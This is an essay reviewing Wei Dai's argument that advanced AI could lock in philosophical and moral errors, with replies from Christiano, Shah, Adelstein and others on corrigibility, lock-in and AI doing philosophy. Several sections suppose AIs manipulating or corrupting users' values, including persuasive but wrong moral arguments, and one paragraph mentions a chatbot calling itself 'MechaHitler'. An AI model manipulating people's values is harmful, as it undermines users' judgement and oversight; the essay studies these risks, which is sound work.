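# Could AI make philosophical and moral errors permanent? Wei Dai's argument and the replies

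## Wei Dai's argument and the terms it uses

The argument from philosophical difficulty is that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and that advanced AI could lead people to act irreversibly on wrong answers. Its main proponent is Wei Dai, a computer engineer with a background in cryptography and cryptocurrency. Dai has made versions of the argument since 2010, mostly in posts and comment threads on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. The research group Forethought interviewed Dai in *Could AI help solve philosophy?* (2026).

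A commenter on Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) illustrated the kind of error at issue with a case in which no machine malfunctions and nobody is malicious. A civilisation decides that happiness is what it values. It sends out self-copying probes, which convert everything they reach into hedonium, a hypothetical material arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The theory of welfare behind the project is mistaken, and people wanted more than happiness. But the probes have converted the people too, so nobody is left to notice the mistake.

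### The basic terms

Dai uses "philosophy" broadly. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) describes it as what people do when they face confusing questions and have no established method for answering them. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it go right or wrong. Philosophical competence is the ability to reach justified answers, or well-placed uncertainty, on questions that have no agreed method for answering them. Uncertainty matters here because a civilisation that knew it was unsure about welfare could have waited before using most of the stars.

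Lock-in means that nobody can change certain values, beliefs or institutions any more, even if they are wrong. Hedonium is an extreme case, but more familiar values could be locked in too. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, the blogger Matthew Adelstein argued that locking in present human values would be a catastrophe on a cosmic scale.

A civilisation could end up with hedonium in two ways. People could make a handoff, meaning that they give AIs the authority to make the most important decisions, and the AIs could then reason badly about welfare. Or people could hold the mistaken theory themselves, and the AIs could faithfully carry out their wishes. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, uses "intent alignment" to mean that an AI is trying to do what its users want. A corrigible AI accepts correction and helps people stay in charge of it. An AI could have both properties and still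 build the probes if its users sincerely asked for them. Teaching AIs to reason better would make a handoff safer, but it wouldn't stop them from faithfully serving mistaken people unless they also argued back.

### How the argument developed

Dai's argument starts from *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), which is about Friendly AI, LessWrong writers' term at the time for a very powerful AI whose goals are good for humanity. Dai wrote that building one seemed to require humans, within decades, either to solve most of the outstanding problems in philosophy or to understand philosophy well enough to program an AI to do it. Dai was not optimistic about either approach, but thought that the second, metaphilosophy, might be slightly easier, or at least that people had put less effort into it.

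Much of the post is about why humans can do philosophy. Natural selection would not have favoured this ability in foragers and farmers. Yet people went from having no concept of probability to the mathematics of gambling, and then to a general theory of how to update beliefs and weigh outcomes. Later they found reasons to think that this theory was wrong or incomplete. Dai contrasted humans with an expected utility maximiser, a machine that always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted payoff. If its programmers also give it a fixed rule for assigning starting probabilities to hypotheses, the machine could be highly intelligent and still have no way to discover that the rule is wrong, because it never questions the rule.

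So intelligence does not guarantee philosophical competence, and much of the later argument depends on this claim. Dai listed three possible explanations of humans' philosophical ability and did not choose between them. The ability might be almost universal among possible minds, with utility maximisers as an odd exception. Evolution might have produced it as a side effect of selecting for something else. Or it might be rare, and humans were lucky to get it. If it is almost universal, capable AIs will probably have it too and much of the worry goes away, but AI developers have no grounds for expecting this if humans were just lucky.

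In the 2010 post, Dai also separates decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, from ethics. A flaw in a rule for updating beliefs looks like a flaw for any mind. Dai thought that objective truth in ethics either does not exist or is much harder to find, and that what people mean by "morality" may depend on details specific to human minds. But Dai's argument does not need moral truth to be objective, because the civilisation in the hedonium case went wrong by its own standards.

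In *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013), Dai gave a fuller account of the questions an AI would face if it took over the universe and tried to make the best possible use of it. The AI would need a complete moral philosophy to determine which arrangements of matter are valuable, and moral philosophy in turn depends on the philosophy of mind, metaphysics and aesthetics. It would also need answers in decision theory, epistemology and the philosophy of mathematics, or it might keep making bad decisions forever. Dai noted that these fields cover essentially all the major areas of philosophy.

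The questions include whether the moral circle extends to insects, or to the simple learning algorithms that programmers train with rewards. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* gives both as examples of unfamiliar cases where people notice that they are confused. Another question is how an agent should make decisions if others can copy it. Dai's more recent list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), also includes probability theory and metaethics, which asks what moral claims mean and whether any of them are true.

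### The stakes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* that every year of delay in settling space is an enormous loss, because the accessible universe could support a vast number of happy lives. He still advised utilitarians to put safety before speed, because settling space eventually matters more than settling it soon.

Dai argued in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) that far more value could be at stake than our own universe can hold. If our universe is a simulation running inside a much larger one, our descendants might be able to influence what happens there, for example by exploiting a flaw in the software or appealing to the altruism of whoever runs it.

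This is very speculative, but one can accept the practical lesson without believing it. Deciding whether to attempt such a thing takes a long chain of philosophical reasoning, and Dai could see no way to get empirical feedback on it. A civilisation might never think of the possibility, might miscalculate the expected value, or might fail to work out how to value the strange entities that live in other universes. Dai therefore wanted AIs whose philosophical competence grows along with their other abilities, so that they can help correct their users' philosophical errors instead of deferring to them.

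Dai anticipated the objection that this is a Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger gets your money by promising an enormous reward that you think is extremely unlikely. Dai was not sure whether it is one, but recommended getting into a position to work out the right thing to do, rather than paying the mugger.

The appeal to astronomical stakes is also limited because not everyone's ethics scales in this way. In the thread under *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*, a commenter who leaned towards negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering comes first, rejected astronomical waste as a description of what people want to avoid. Dai replied that preventing astronomical suffering would require solving the same philosophical problems. That seems right, but Dai conceded that the post reflected only one part of Dai's own moral outlook, the part that sees no upper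 bound on how much value there can be.

### Five routes to a good outcome

The best-known version of the argument is a short post, *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019). It lists five ways things could go right, assuming everything else about the AI goes well. It gives one general reason for doubting all five, which is that humans are themselves unsafe, competition puts everyone under pressure, and coordination is hard. Dai's more specific reasons are mostly in the 2013 post and the 2019 comments.

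People could *solve the philosophy in advance* by answering all the important questions and programming the answers into the AI. Philosophers have worked on some of these questions for centuries without settling them. The builders would also have to foresee every philosophical problem that the AI might meet until the end of the universe. In a 2013 post, Dai mentions a few that people can already see coming, such as the AI radically changing its picture of what the world is made of, and asks what else they might be missing.

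One approach is to solve metaphilosophy. If people understood philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, they could program it into an AI and let the AI handle new problems. In 2013 Dai thought this might be the most promising approach. He said there was no strong evidence that the problem was too hard for humans, because so few people had tried to solve it. But there was also no visible progress and no clear hint about how to begin.

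*Learn philosophy from humans.* An AI could learn philosophical reasoning from people, or consult simulations of them, without anyone understanding how the reasoning works. Dai worries that this would make the reasoning hard to test or debug. Some designs also need the AI to become superhumanly powerful before it can answer its philosophical questions. Nobody can test such an AI safely, and it is not clear what prevents a disaster in the meantime. One commenter suggested waiting until engineers can emulate human brains, then giving the AI a goal that refers to a protected group of emulated researchers. Dai found it fairly convincing that brain-inspired AI or cruder emulations would probably arrive first. Training on philosophers' writing has a further problem, because the text does not show the changing state of mind that produced it.

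Humanity could stop and think by halting technological progress after it has AI but before it settles space. It would then go through a long reflection, a proposed period in which a secure humanity works out its values before taking radical, irreversible steps. The 2019 post describes a reflection lasting thousands or millions of years. Dai thought it fairly likely that at least a hundred years would be necessary, and saw little strategic difference between that and the longer figures. Everyone would have to hold back for longer than any living person's career, even though they already had the technology to go ahead.

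AIs could stay corrigible to their users, some of whom care about getting philosophy right. The AIs would protect these users and secure them a fair share of the universe until they find the answers. This works only if enough users care and ignorance causes no disaster before then. The users would also need protection from value corruption, which happens when manipulation or unfamiliar conditions change a person's values in a way the person would reject on careful reflection. Dai had not seen a plausible sketch of such protection that did not require solving hard philosophical problems.

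I don't think philosophy alone can settle the doubts about corrigibility and a long pause, because they depend on how people and governments behave.

Success on any one of the routes would be enough. If five routes each had a one-in-five chance of working and were independent, the chance that at least one works would be about 67%. But given Dai's general reason for doubt, the routes would not be independent and would tend to fail together. Competitive pressure, for instance, would make it harder both to wait for a solution to metaphilosophy and to keep a pause going.

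### A toy calculation

Within a route, however, many answers may have to be right at once, which lowers the chance of success. Suppose, as an illustration, that a good future depends on ten questions, and that a civilisation has a 0.8 probability of answering each correctly, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all ten right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. To have an 80% chance of getting all ten right, it would need about a 98% chance on each.

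Independence is a strong assumption. The same people, or the same AIs, would be answering all ten questions, and whatever makes them good or bad at one would probably affect the rest. If the civilisation is equally likely to be a good reasoner, with a 0.95 chance of getting each question right, or a poor one, with a 0.65 chance, the average chance per question is still 0.8. If the answers were perfectly correlated, it would get either all ten right or all ten wrong.

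| How the errors are related | All ten right | At least eight right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 11% | 68% |
| Good or poor reasoner, equally likely | 31% | 63% |
| All right or all wrong | 80% | 80% |

Moderate correlation almost triples the chance of a perfect score, but it slightly lowers the chance of getting at least eight right, because a poor reasoner's mistakes cluster. If eight out of ten is good enough, the chance of success is much higher than 11% in every row.

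Whether eight right answers are good enough depends on how much value each mistake destroys. If errors are independent and one wrong answer destroys all the value of the future, the civilisation gets 11% of the best possible value on average. If each wrong answer halves the value, it gets about 35%, and if each removes only a tenth, about 82%. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, lean towards the pessimistic end of this range. They model the value of the future as a product of many factors, so doing badly on any one of them is enough to lose most of the value. Nobody has measured any of these numbers, including the 0.8, and the example only shows which assumptions the result depends on.

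### Two objections from the 2019 thread

A commenter called Shmi objected that, outside a mathematical proof, a claim that there are only so many ways for something to happen is usually an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that the list contained only the routes that Dai and others had come up with so far. But if people work on a problem for some time and every plausible approach looks difficult, Dai argued, that is still useful evidence that the problem is hard.

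Shmi accepted this as an indicator, then gave an example from physics of an obstacle that only looked fatal. Soviet physicists rejected quantum field theory for years because its calculations ran into the Landau pole, an energy at which the strength of an interaction appears to become infinite. Yet the quantum field theory of electromagnetism became the most precise theory in physics, even though its mathematics remained inconsistent. Shmi suspected that AI alignment could similarly make adequate progress without resolving every philosophical difficulty.

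The example is a good one, but physicists could check their inconsistent theory against experiments, and Dai complains that philosophy has no such check. Commenters did add to the list. Greylag proposed that progress in AI might make the philosophical problems easier, as computer tournaments between simple strategies had once helped people think about cooperation, but thought this was probably a special case of corrigibility. Avturchin suggested never acting on a philosophical answer in an irreversible way, which would still require people to coordinate on restraint. Dai's inference from difficulty is weakest for metaphilosophy because, by Dai's own account, hardly anyone had worked on it.

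Another commenter, William_S, suggested that an optimal future might require complete answers to philosophical questions, while a pretty good one that avoids the bad outcomes might require far fewer. Dai agreed that we have a significant chance of getting lucky in this way. For example, influencing larger universes may turn out to be impossible or not worthwhile, in which case nothing is lost if nobody solves that problem. But Dai did not think anyone trying to minimise existential risk should rely on that luck.

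William_S was content with a future in which beings descended from humans live happy lives but miss out on the larger possibilities. By that standard, Dai had made a case for putting more effort into philosophy, because a lot of value is at risk, but had not shown that a pretty good future is out of reach without it. MacAskill and Moorhouse later considered the same question in *No Easy Eutopia* and concluded that even a world of abundance, in which everyone today gets most of what they want for themselves, could fall dramatically short of the best. They admit that this isn't intuitively obvious. Given how they measure value, their conclusion would mean preferring a 60–40 gamble between a near-ideal future and extinction to a guarantee of futures that seem truly wonderful. Many people would refuse that gamble, which gives them a reason to side with William_S.

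Dai's second reply does not depend on wanting the best possible future. AIs that corrupt human values could also spoil a pretty good future, and Dai saw few ways to prevent this other than much more philosophical progress. Similarly, in the hedonium case, a civilisation with modest ambitions can do without most philosophical answers, but it still has to recognise that the theory of welfare behind hedonium is mistaken before the probes leave.

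## The case for solving alignment first and leaving philosophy for later

Paul Christiano replies to Dai, in effect, that people don't have to launch hedonium probes as soon as they have built an advanced AI. If the AI is trying to help its users and accepts correction, they can keep thinking about welfare as long as they need. On this view, most of philosophy can wait, but alignment is urgent because people may get only one chance at it.

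### Christiano's reply

Christiano made the argument in a 2016 discussion of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an AI infers what people want from what they do. In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Stuart Armstrong (2016) had argued that such an AI would have to do moral philosophy well, as a human would, although nobody can define what that means. In the comments, Dai complained that few researchers outside a small circle acknowledged this part of the problem.

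Christiano asked whether technology outpacing philosophy was a problem separate from the rest of AI risk. He disagreed with the earlier argument that developers needed to resolve a wide range of philosophical questions before building AI because they would have to lock in the answers then. He accepted that ignorance does harm in the meantime, since people still have to decide how much extinction risk to accept for the sake of speed, or how to bargain with one another. But he guessed that philosophical errors would do only modest damage over the next subjective century, meaning a hundred years as experienced by whoever is doing the thinking. If AIs think much faster than people, that could be a few calendar years.

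Christiano called this estimate tentative. He also thought, though again without much confidence, that Dai overestimated how much more AI would help technology than philosophy. He was much more confident that researchers should treat metaphilosophy and "AI control", which here means alignment, as separate problems. Dai replied that he knew of nothing more productive for Christiano to work on. But he worried that other researchers would leave out the further difficulties and so give policymakers the impression that learning people's preferences was enough.

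Dai has also objected to how Christiano separates alignment from competence. Christiano's definition treats helping people understand their values, or defend those values against manipulation, as a matter of competence, so an AI can be intent-aligned and still be bad at it. Dai found the distinction useful but thought it wrongly classed some of the urgent problems as competence problems.

The most developed version of Christiano's view, *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021), explains how aligned AI could give people time to think. In it, two rivals, Alice and Bob, hand their competition over to AIs. The AIs make money, fight wars and keep their owners safe while Alice and Bob work out what they want. Once they know, they tell the AIs how to use the influence the AIs have gained. This would be much easier to arrange than getting Alice and Bob to stop competing. If the AIs shield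 them well enough, their conclusions won't depend much on who is winning.

This plan needs aligned AIs, because misaligned ones would end up competing with their owners, which is a good reason to put alignment first. But Christiano saw a gap in it, because Alice and Bob have to talk to each other to think well, and each has a motive to manipulate the other. He did not think intent alignment addresses this, and he was not sure there is a clean answer.

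### How far apart Christiano and Dai are

In 2018 Christiano described his disagreement with Dai as mild and quantitative. He agreed that some inputs make people behave badly, and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. They differed over how important each problem was and how much difference further work on it would make. Christiano had also spent years on intent alignment and thought he had a strong comparative advantage there.

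In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10–20% worse in expectation, after allowing for the chance that alignment succeeds. In the comments under *Decoupling deliberation from competition* that year, Dai asked how much of the future's potential value people would lose by failing to deliberate correctly, and suggested more than 50%. Christiano guessed 10% from easy failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% from hard ones.

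By Christiano's estimates, bad deliberation destroys about as much value as misalignment. Suppose misalignment destroys 15% of the value and bad deliberation destroys 20% of what is left. Halving the loss from misalignment would save 6% of the total, and halving the loss from bad deliberation would save 8.5%. With Dai's figure of 50% for bad deliberation, the savings would be about 4% and 21%. Christiano rated the two problems as comparably important. He added that people invest 10 to 100 times less in deliberation, which he called a strong prima facie case for giving it priority.

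The case for doing alignment first therefore has to rest on timing and on the claim that extra work on alignment achieves more than extra work on philosophy, rather than on the size of the loss. Timing matters because a misaligned AI could end deliberation before it reaches any conclusions.

Christiano's interview with Filan weakens the argument from timing. He said that many later risks will fall to a civilisation largely run by AIs, and in some sense are not ours to deal with. But he placed the risk of deliberation going down a bad path in the early transition, when AIs are not yet competent enough to help much and people have to do a lot of the work. This risk scared him because a society that has gone down a bad path will be happy with where it is, and nobody outside will tell it to try again. He mentioned Dai as someone who often argues that there are risks of this kind, in which humanity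 survives but does the wrong thing with space.

In 2016 Christiano argued that developers don't have to lock anything in, but by 2021 he was worried that people would choose to. He thought the main source of the easy failures was the ability to lock in a suboptimal view, and called this one of his largest concerns about AI after alignment. He was inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible.

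Dai thought Christiano's estimates implied that almost everyone would eventually give up their bad ideas, and asked why he expected that. Dai argued that good habits of reasoning spread from the European Enlightenment largely through conquest, or because other societies had to compete. If AIs take over the competition, those habits might drift at random, like fashions in clothing. Dai said he was already seeing severe backsliding, and gave the example of someone he had trusted with much of his money who had become afraid for his life because he was going to get a COVID vaccine.

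Christiano saw little empirical support for widespread permanent backsliding, and Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence of permanence. A few bad years don't prove that societies never recover. But past recoveries aren't very reassuring either, because they happened while societies were competing with one another, and Christiano's plan would remove much of that competitive pressure.

### How AI could corrupt its users' values

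Christiano's plan also depends on people's judgement staying reliable when they are exposed to powerful AI. In 2018 Dai gave a reason to doubt this by comparing people with machine learning systems. An image classifier works well on pictures like the ones it trained on but can fail badly on unfamiliar ones. It also has adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make it give the wrong answer. Dai saw no reason why human values should be free of similar problems. They may make sense only in a small range of familiar conditions and give more or less random answers outside it.

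One commenter trusted gut feelings more than reflection because gut feelings stop people from killing for a grand theory. Dai asked the commenter to imagine that a game they were playing on a very powerful computer had accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Should the player shut it down? Gut feelings developed in a world without such creatures. Leaving the game running isn't a safe default either, since it might use resources that could create more value elsewhere.

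An AI that is sincerely trying to help could corrupt people's values by accident. It could give people power faster than they develop morally, or offer them something far more addictive than social media. In trying to find out what a user likes most, it could in effect be searching for adversarial examples. If a user asked it for moral arguments, it could produce ones that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

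Other people's AIs could also deliberately manipulate users into accepting new values, and Dai thinks the attacker has the advantage. An AI can learn to manipulate people fairly easily because it is easy to measure whether the target has accepted the new values. A defending AI has to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to define the difference. Users could block all outside messages, but this would also stop them from learning. People who are certain of their simple values could accept that, but people who are unsure need to keep learning, so the conflict favours those who are least likely to correct their own mistakes.

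Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, thought the analogy between humans and image classifiers was weaker than it seems, because human reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the ones people evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on inputs very close to their training data. Dai replied that reasoning and intuition can check each other but are sometimes wrong in the same direction. He suggested Nazism and cults as cases where people had already exploited this weakness in others. These examples show that the weakness is real, but not how much worse an AI could make it.

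### Could people and AIs solve the problem together?

Shah was more optimistic. In the comments under Dai's 2019 post, he said he thought the corrigible route was the most likely to work. It would require that enough of the overseers, the people who supervise the AIs, cared about getting philosophy right. Such people already think about value corruption, so they would warn the AI about it, and a corrigible AI would take care. Deliberate corruption seemed to him more like an incentive problem, which policy work might solve.

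Dai replied that AI companies compete for customers, so their AIs will tend to do what users want, including risky things. He added that if the overseers can refuse users' requests, they hold tremendous power, which is itself corrupting. Shah agreed that this was a problem, but hoped that most of the power would stay with the overseers and that governance would prevent users from seriously harming everyone else.

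A harder objection was that a corrigible AI can corrupt its user by asking for guidance, which it will often need in a fast-moving world. For instance, it might ask whether its user would like to stop feeling guilt, and the user might never have wanted this before hearing that it was possible. But an AI that avoids all such questions has to make many decisions without knowing what its user wants.

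Shah suggested that the AI could hold back any risky questions until it and the overseer had worked out a theory of value corruption. This plan is reasonable if the AI can recognise the risky questions before it has the theory, and nobody else moves ahead while it waits. Dai doubted that the AI would be much help with the theory. Solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so if people have made little progress by the time they build human-level AI, the AI may not make much either. Shah called this a crux and asked for arguments. He removed the optimistic statement from his newsletter because he had no good arguments for it, but remained optimistic.

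Dai also proposed a way to recover from corruption. The AI would work out what idealised versions of its users would conclude if they lived in a safe environment and met new experiences only when they were ready. It would then use those conclusions to undo the damage. Shah thought people could develop this method with a corrigible AI's help. Dai wanted them to start earlier, because any corruption before the AI switched to the new design would probably remain.

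In a 2025 exchange with Dai, a philosopher who now works full-time on AI safety described more specifically how AI could help. The assistants would have no philosophical views of their own to act on. When asked a question, they would list every possible answer, the most serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Human philosophers spend whole careers on a small part of this work, and their successors can't fully trust the results because human philosophers make errors.

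Dai replied that the number of arguments grows exponentially, and nobody knows how many a given problem requires. Philosophers who have read the same literature still reach different conclusions. The map could also become too long for anyone to read in time, and many people would be tempted to let the AIs draw the conclusions.

The philosopher's own explanation of slow progress supports part of this reply. He noted that checking a philosophical argument isn't much quicker than producing one. If so, readers couldn't check a map that AIs had made a thousand times larger and would have to trust the AIs that drew it. But even an imperfect map could have helped in the hedonium case, by showing the civilisation that its theory of welfare had serious rivals.

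### Would AI widen the gap between technology and philosophy?

Dai predicted in the 2016 thread under Armstrong's post that moral philosophy would be one of the last activities to benefit much from AI. AI had first helped with activities that people understand mathematically, such as chess, scientific calculation and proofs.

Suppose AI makes technological progress 10 times faster and philosophical progress 3 times faster. Ten years would then bring as much technological progress as people would make in 100 years without AI, and as much philosophical progress as they would make in 30.

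| Speed-up from AI | Technology after ten years | Philosophy after ten years | Philosophy when technology reaches 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Technology 10×, philosophy 3× | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Both 10× | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Technology 10×, philosophy 12× | 100 | 120 | 120 |

If AI makes technology advance 10 times as fast and philosophy 3 times as fast, then after ten years people have three times as much philosophy as they would have had without AI. This helps them if they have to make an irreversible choice by a certain date. But if a new technology forces the choice, such as probes that can settle the galaxy, they face it with 30 years' worth of philosophy instead of 100. They could make up the other 70 in a little over 23 calendar years, but only if nobody used the probes in the meantime. Christiano's case for leaving philosophy for later depends on people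 having that time.

Shah questioned whether AI would widen the gap between technology and philosophy. Technology already moves faster than philosophy, he argued in a comment on Dai's post, so Dai has to show that the gap would grow faster with AI than without it. Shah thought the gap might even shrink. Animals have some capacity for technology and none for philosophy, and humans are only just capable of philosophy, so there may be more room to improve at it. AIs can also learn from the large amount of philosophical writing on the internet. Shah described his intuitions about this as extremely fragile and probably wrong.

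Dai answered that there are probably at least ten times as many scientific and engineering papers as philosophy papers. He thought it more important that engineers can test a design, which lets them push AI much harder without getting bad results. Shah agreed for cases where developers apply machine learning directly to the two fields, but he doubted that the argument would hold if AIs had to build on human reasoning, since that might slow both fields alike.

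Dai also expected developers to spend more on technical ability because market demand is greater there. Shah replied that people already put more effort into technology than into philosophy. The human pace in the first row of the table already reflects this difference, so lower spending on philosophy widens the gap only if AI developers neglect philosophy even more than society does. Dai's point about testing is stronger, because it gives a reason for AI to help one field more than the other. But nobody has measured how much AI speeds up either field.

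### Problems that leaders can see

Dai's more recent reply is that working on alignment first could leave less time for everything else. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and are therefore unlikely to deploy an AI while it looks unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure or fall in a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy an AI without solving them. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to delay deployment, which leaves people less time to find any illegible problems that remain.

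Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems could have low or negative expected value, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, he wrote that AIs' philosophical competence still seemed largely illegible and therefore neglected.

Christiano answered an earlier version of this argument, and Dai restated his answer in the 2025 post. Christiano's answer was that aligning current models is a legible problem, but researchers may have to work on it to learn what they need to align much more capable models, which is a less legible problem. Dai responded that even less legible problems may exist, and that working on those would be safer and more valuable.

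A commenter doubted that leaders would hold back even for problems they can see. The commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. The philosopher in the 2025 exchange also thought there was a big chance the world would press ahead without solving any of the current technical problems in alignment.

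If they are right, solving alignment doesn't bring deployment forward, and Dai's argument that this work could do harm fails. But people would then have little time for philosophy before deployment, whichever problem researchers worked on, and Christiano's plan would depend on people having that time afterward. The commenter who had cited the Pentagon contract thought most of the philosophical problems could wait until after deployment if the AI is corrigible, but also thought the public might press for corrections that replaced the AI's right answers with wrong ones.

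## Can AI learn to do philosophy well?

Christiano and Dai would have much less to disagree about if AIs turned out to be good at philosophy. People could get sound advice on welfare or value corruption before doing anything irreversible, and it would matter less if they stopped checking the advice.

### Philosophy as one more science

Timothy Williamson, formerly the Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, holds that philosophy is a science. Like mathematics, it isn't a natural science, but he thinks it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another.

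*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a 2026 LessWrong post, considers what this would mean for AI. If philosophers use much the same methods as other scientists, an AI that can do research in physics and mathematics should be able to do philosophy too. And if philosophy advances through thousands of small contributions rather than a few visionary insights, developers could set many copies of an AI to work on subproblems at once.

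The post nevertheless concludes, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson. Dai argues that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, so it would be suspicious if the same AI methods happened to suit both. A commenter added that philosophy has no formal model comparable to the imperfect one that logic and set theory give mathematics. Science has a similar model in Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for making predictions that favours simple explanations. Another commenter thought philosophers easily get stuck in wrong answers because they get no corrective feedback from reality.

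Williamson could accept most of this. Feedback comes much faster in some sciences than in others, and philosophy could be one of the slow ones. But then his view implies only that AIs will automate philosophy eventually, and Dai worries that they will do it too late.

### Adelstein's ladder and Shulman's contest

In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, estimates a roughly 60% chance that it is possible to build AIs that can find correct answers to the major questions of ethics. He doesn't predict when anyone might build them. Even if AIs fall short of this, he thinks they will probably get closer to the right answers than humans do.

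Adelstein's argument rests largely on an analogy with people. Evolution selected for reproduction, not for true beliefs about the nature of time, yet people seem to have some philosophical knowledge. AI developers can aim at philosophical competence directly, so they should be able to do better. He also points out that philosophy needs few experiments, so progress could be quick once AIs are good at it.

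The analogy is weaker if humans were just lucky to get this ability, one of the explanations Dai considered in 2010. Adelstein discusses a related worry, that an AI unable to feel pain might not see what is bad about pain. He replies that AIs pick up many human intuitions from their training data, and that people could build conscious AIs to do philosophy if they had to.

Adelstein thinks current models are worse at philosophy than PhD students but better than most undergraduates. He thinks models that became very sharp philosophers would improve on human decision-makers, but would probably still miss most of the future's potential value, because the best philosophers are far from agreeing. So he looks for ways to make models much better at philosophy than humans.

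One proposal starts with human philosophers grading AIs on the quality of their reasoning rather than on their conclusions. Developers would use the grades to train AIs that are somewhat better at philosophy than the graders. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people being better at recognising good philosophy than at producing it. For example, many readers can tell that Derek Parfit's work on ethics is excellent, though few could write anything as good.

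Adelstein admits that this could fail. At some level, graders might stop recognising philosophy better than their own. Or good reasoning might not settle the answer. If the ideal Kantian is as good a philosopher as the ideal utilitarian, better grading won't make them agree. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought, doubted that AIs grading AIs would work as well as it needs to. They also discussed the risk that people would select against moral conclusions that seem weird and so lock in something mediocre.

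Grading errors could also build up. If each generation had a 5% chance of rewarding a subtle flaw that its successors then inherited, the chance of at least one such flaw after ten generations would be about 40%. Even the first step is uncertain. The philosopher in the 2025 exchange with Dai thought checking a philosophical argument isn't much quicker than producing one.

Another plan, which Adelstein considers arguably the most promising, comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of how superhuman AI might change the world. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to form beliefs in different ways. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple general theories. The developers would find out which AIs do best on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting,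 and then put the philosophical questions to the winner or to a mix of the best performers.

This contest would eliminate AIs that reason badly, but it might not separate AIs that reason equally well from different starting points. Suppose two AIs are equally good at forecasting elections and proving theorems, but one finds it obvious that only happiness matters and the other doesn't. They would get the same score but give opposite advice about hedonium.

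Adelstein concedes that moral knowledge may depend on having the right intuitions, but he expects superintelligent AIs to be free of some human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because it is hard to picture. He also says that if this plan can't produce good philosophers, it is hard to see how people could be sure that an AI had the right answers. That is a good reason to try the plan, but not to do anything irreversible based on its results.

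Shulman is confident that AI can eventually learn to do philosophy well. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he listed philosophy among the fields where AI could extend advanced knowledge to questions that people now treat as matters of judgement. He was less sure that AI advisers would be good enough, or that people would have reason to trust them, in time for the early decisions about AI itself.

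### A machine that may never finish

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai compares philosophy to a kind of computer, described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can edit what it has already printed. An ordinary program prints its answer and stops, but this machine may run forever. It counts as solving a problem if it settles on the right answer after a finite number of edits, though nobody watching can tell whether the current answer is final.

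Dai thinks philosophy is a lot like this. A proof can settle a debate in mathematics, but no fixed number of rounds of argument may be enough to settle every debate in philosophy. Even after believing for three centuries that only happiness matters, the hedonium civilisation can't rule out that the next argument will change its mind.

People who depended on such a machine without understanding it would want to protect it, which is one way to see the case for a long reflection. They could also train an AI to imitate it. But the training data would show only the machine's visible behaviour, and nobody could check whether the imitation would eventually reach the same answers.

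To explain what an imitation might miss, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts. People propose ideas and arguments, they judge the ones they already have, and what they learn changes how they do both in future. Dai thinks an AI could perhaps learn to judge arguments without too much difficulty. But it would have few examples from which to learn how people come up with new ideas, and it can't observe the changes in a philosopher's mind.

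A developer might therefore train an AI only to judge arguments and then search for the arguments it rates most highly. Dai thinks this has some chance of working. But a powerful search could find bad arguments that fool the judge, and the judge's standards would never develop. For example, serious philosophers once believed logical positivism, which held that claims nobody could verify were meaningless. An AI that learned its standards from those philosophers and never revised them might still dismiss most of metaphysics.

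A commenter was more optimistic, suggesting that researchers could build better and better models of philosophical reasoning and test them against human reasoning the models hadn't seen. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could have some confidence in actions that most of the models rated acceptable. Adelstein also treats agreement between different AIs as evidence that they are tracking the truth. Dai replied that researchers could easily miss an error because they didn't know to test for it, and that there may be whole classes of philosophical problems nobody has thought of yet.

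Agreement between models is also weak evidence when they have learned from similar texts. In one experiment, seven language models simulated the views of 277 professional philosophers. The simulated answers to different questions were much more closely correlated than the philosophers' real answers, creating a false consensus.

The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that the leading models disagree on ethical dilemmas, and describes Claude as the conscientious model and Grok as the obedient one. It also compares these stances to product features. If companies choose their models' stances partly to suit their customers, the disagreement doesn't reveal much about ethics.

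### Would people notice bad philosophy?

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compared AI's attempts at philosophy to its attempts at drawing hands. Image generators could then produce beautiful landscapes but often drew hands with six fingers. One explanation was that their training data contained too few good pictures of hands. Good philosophical writing is scarce too. But philosophy has no test as quick as counting fingers, and good examples take longer to produce than pictures of hands.

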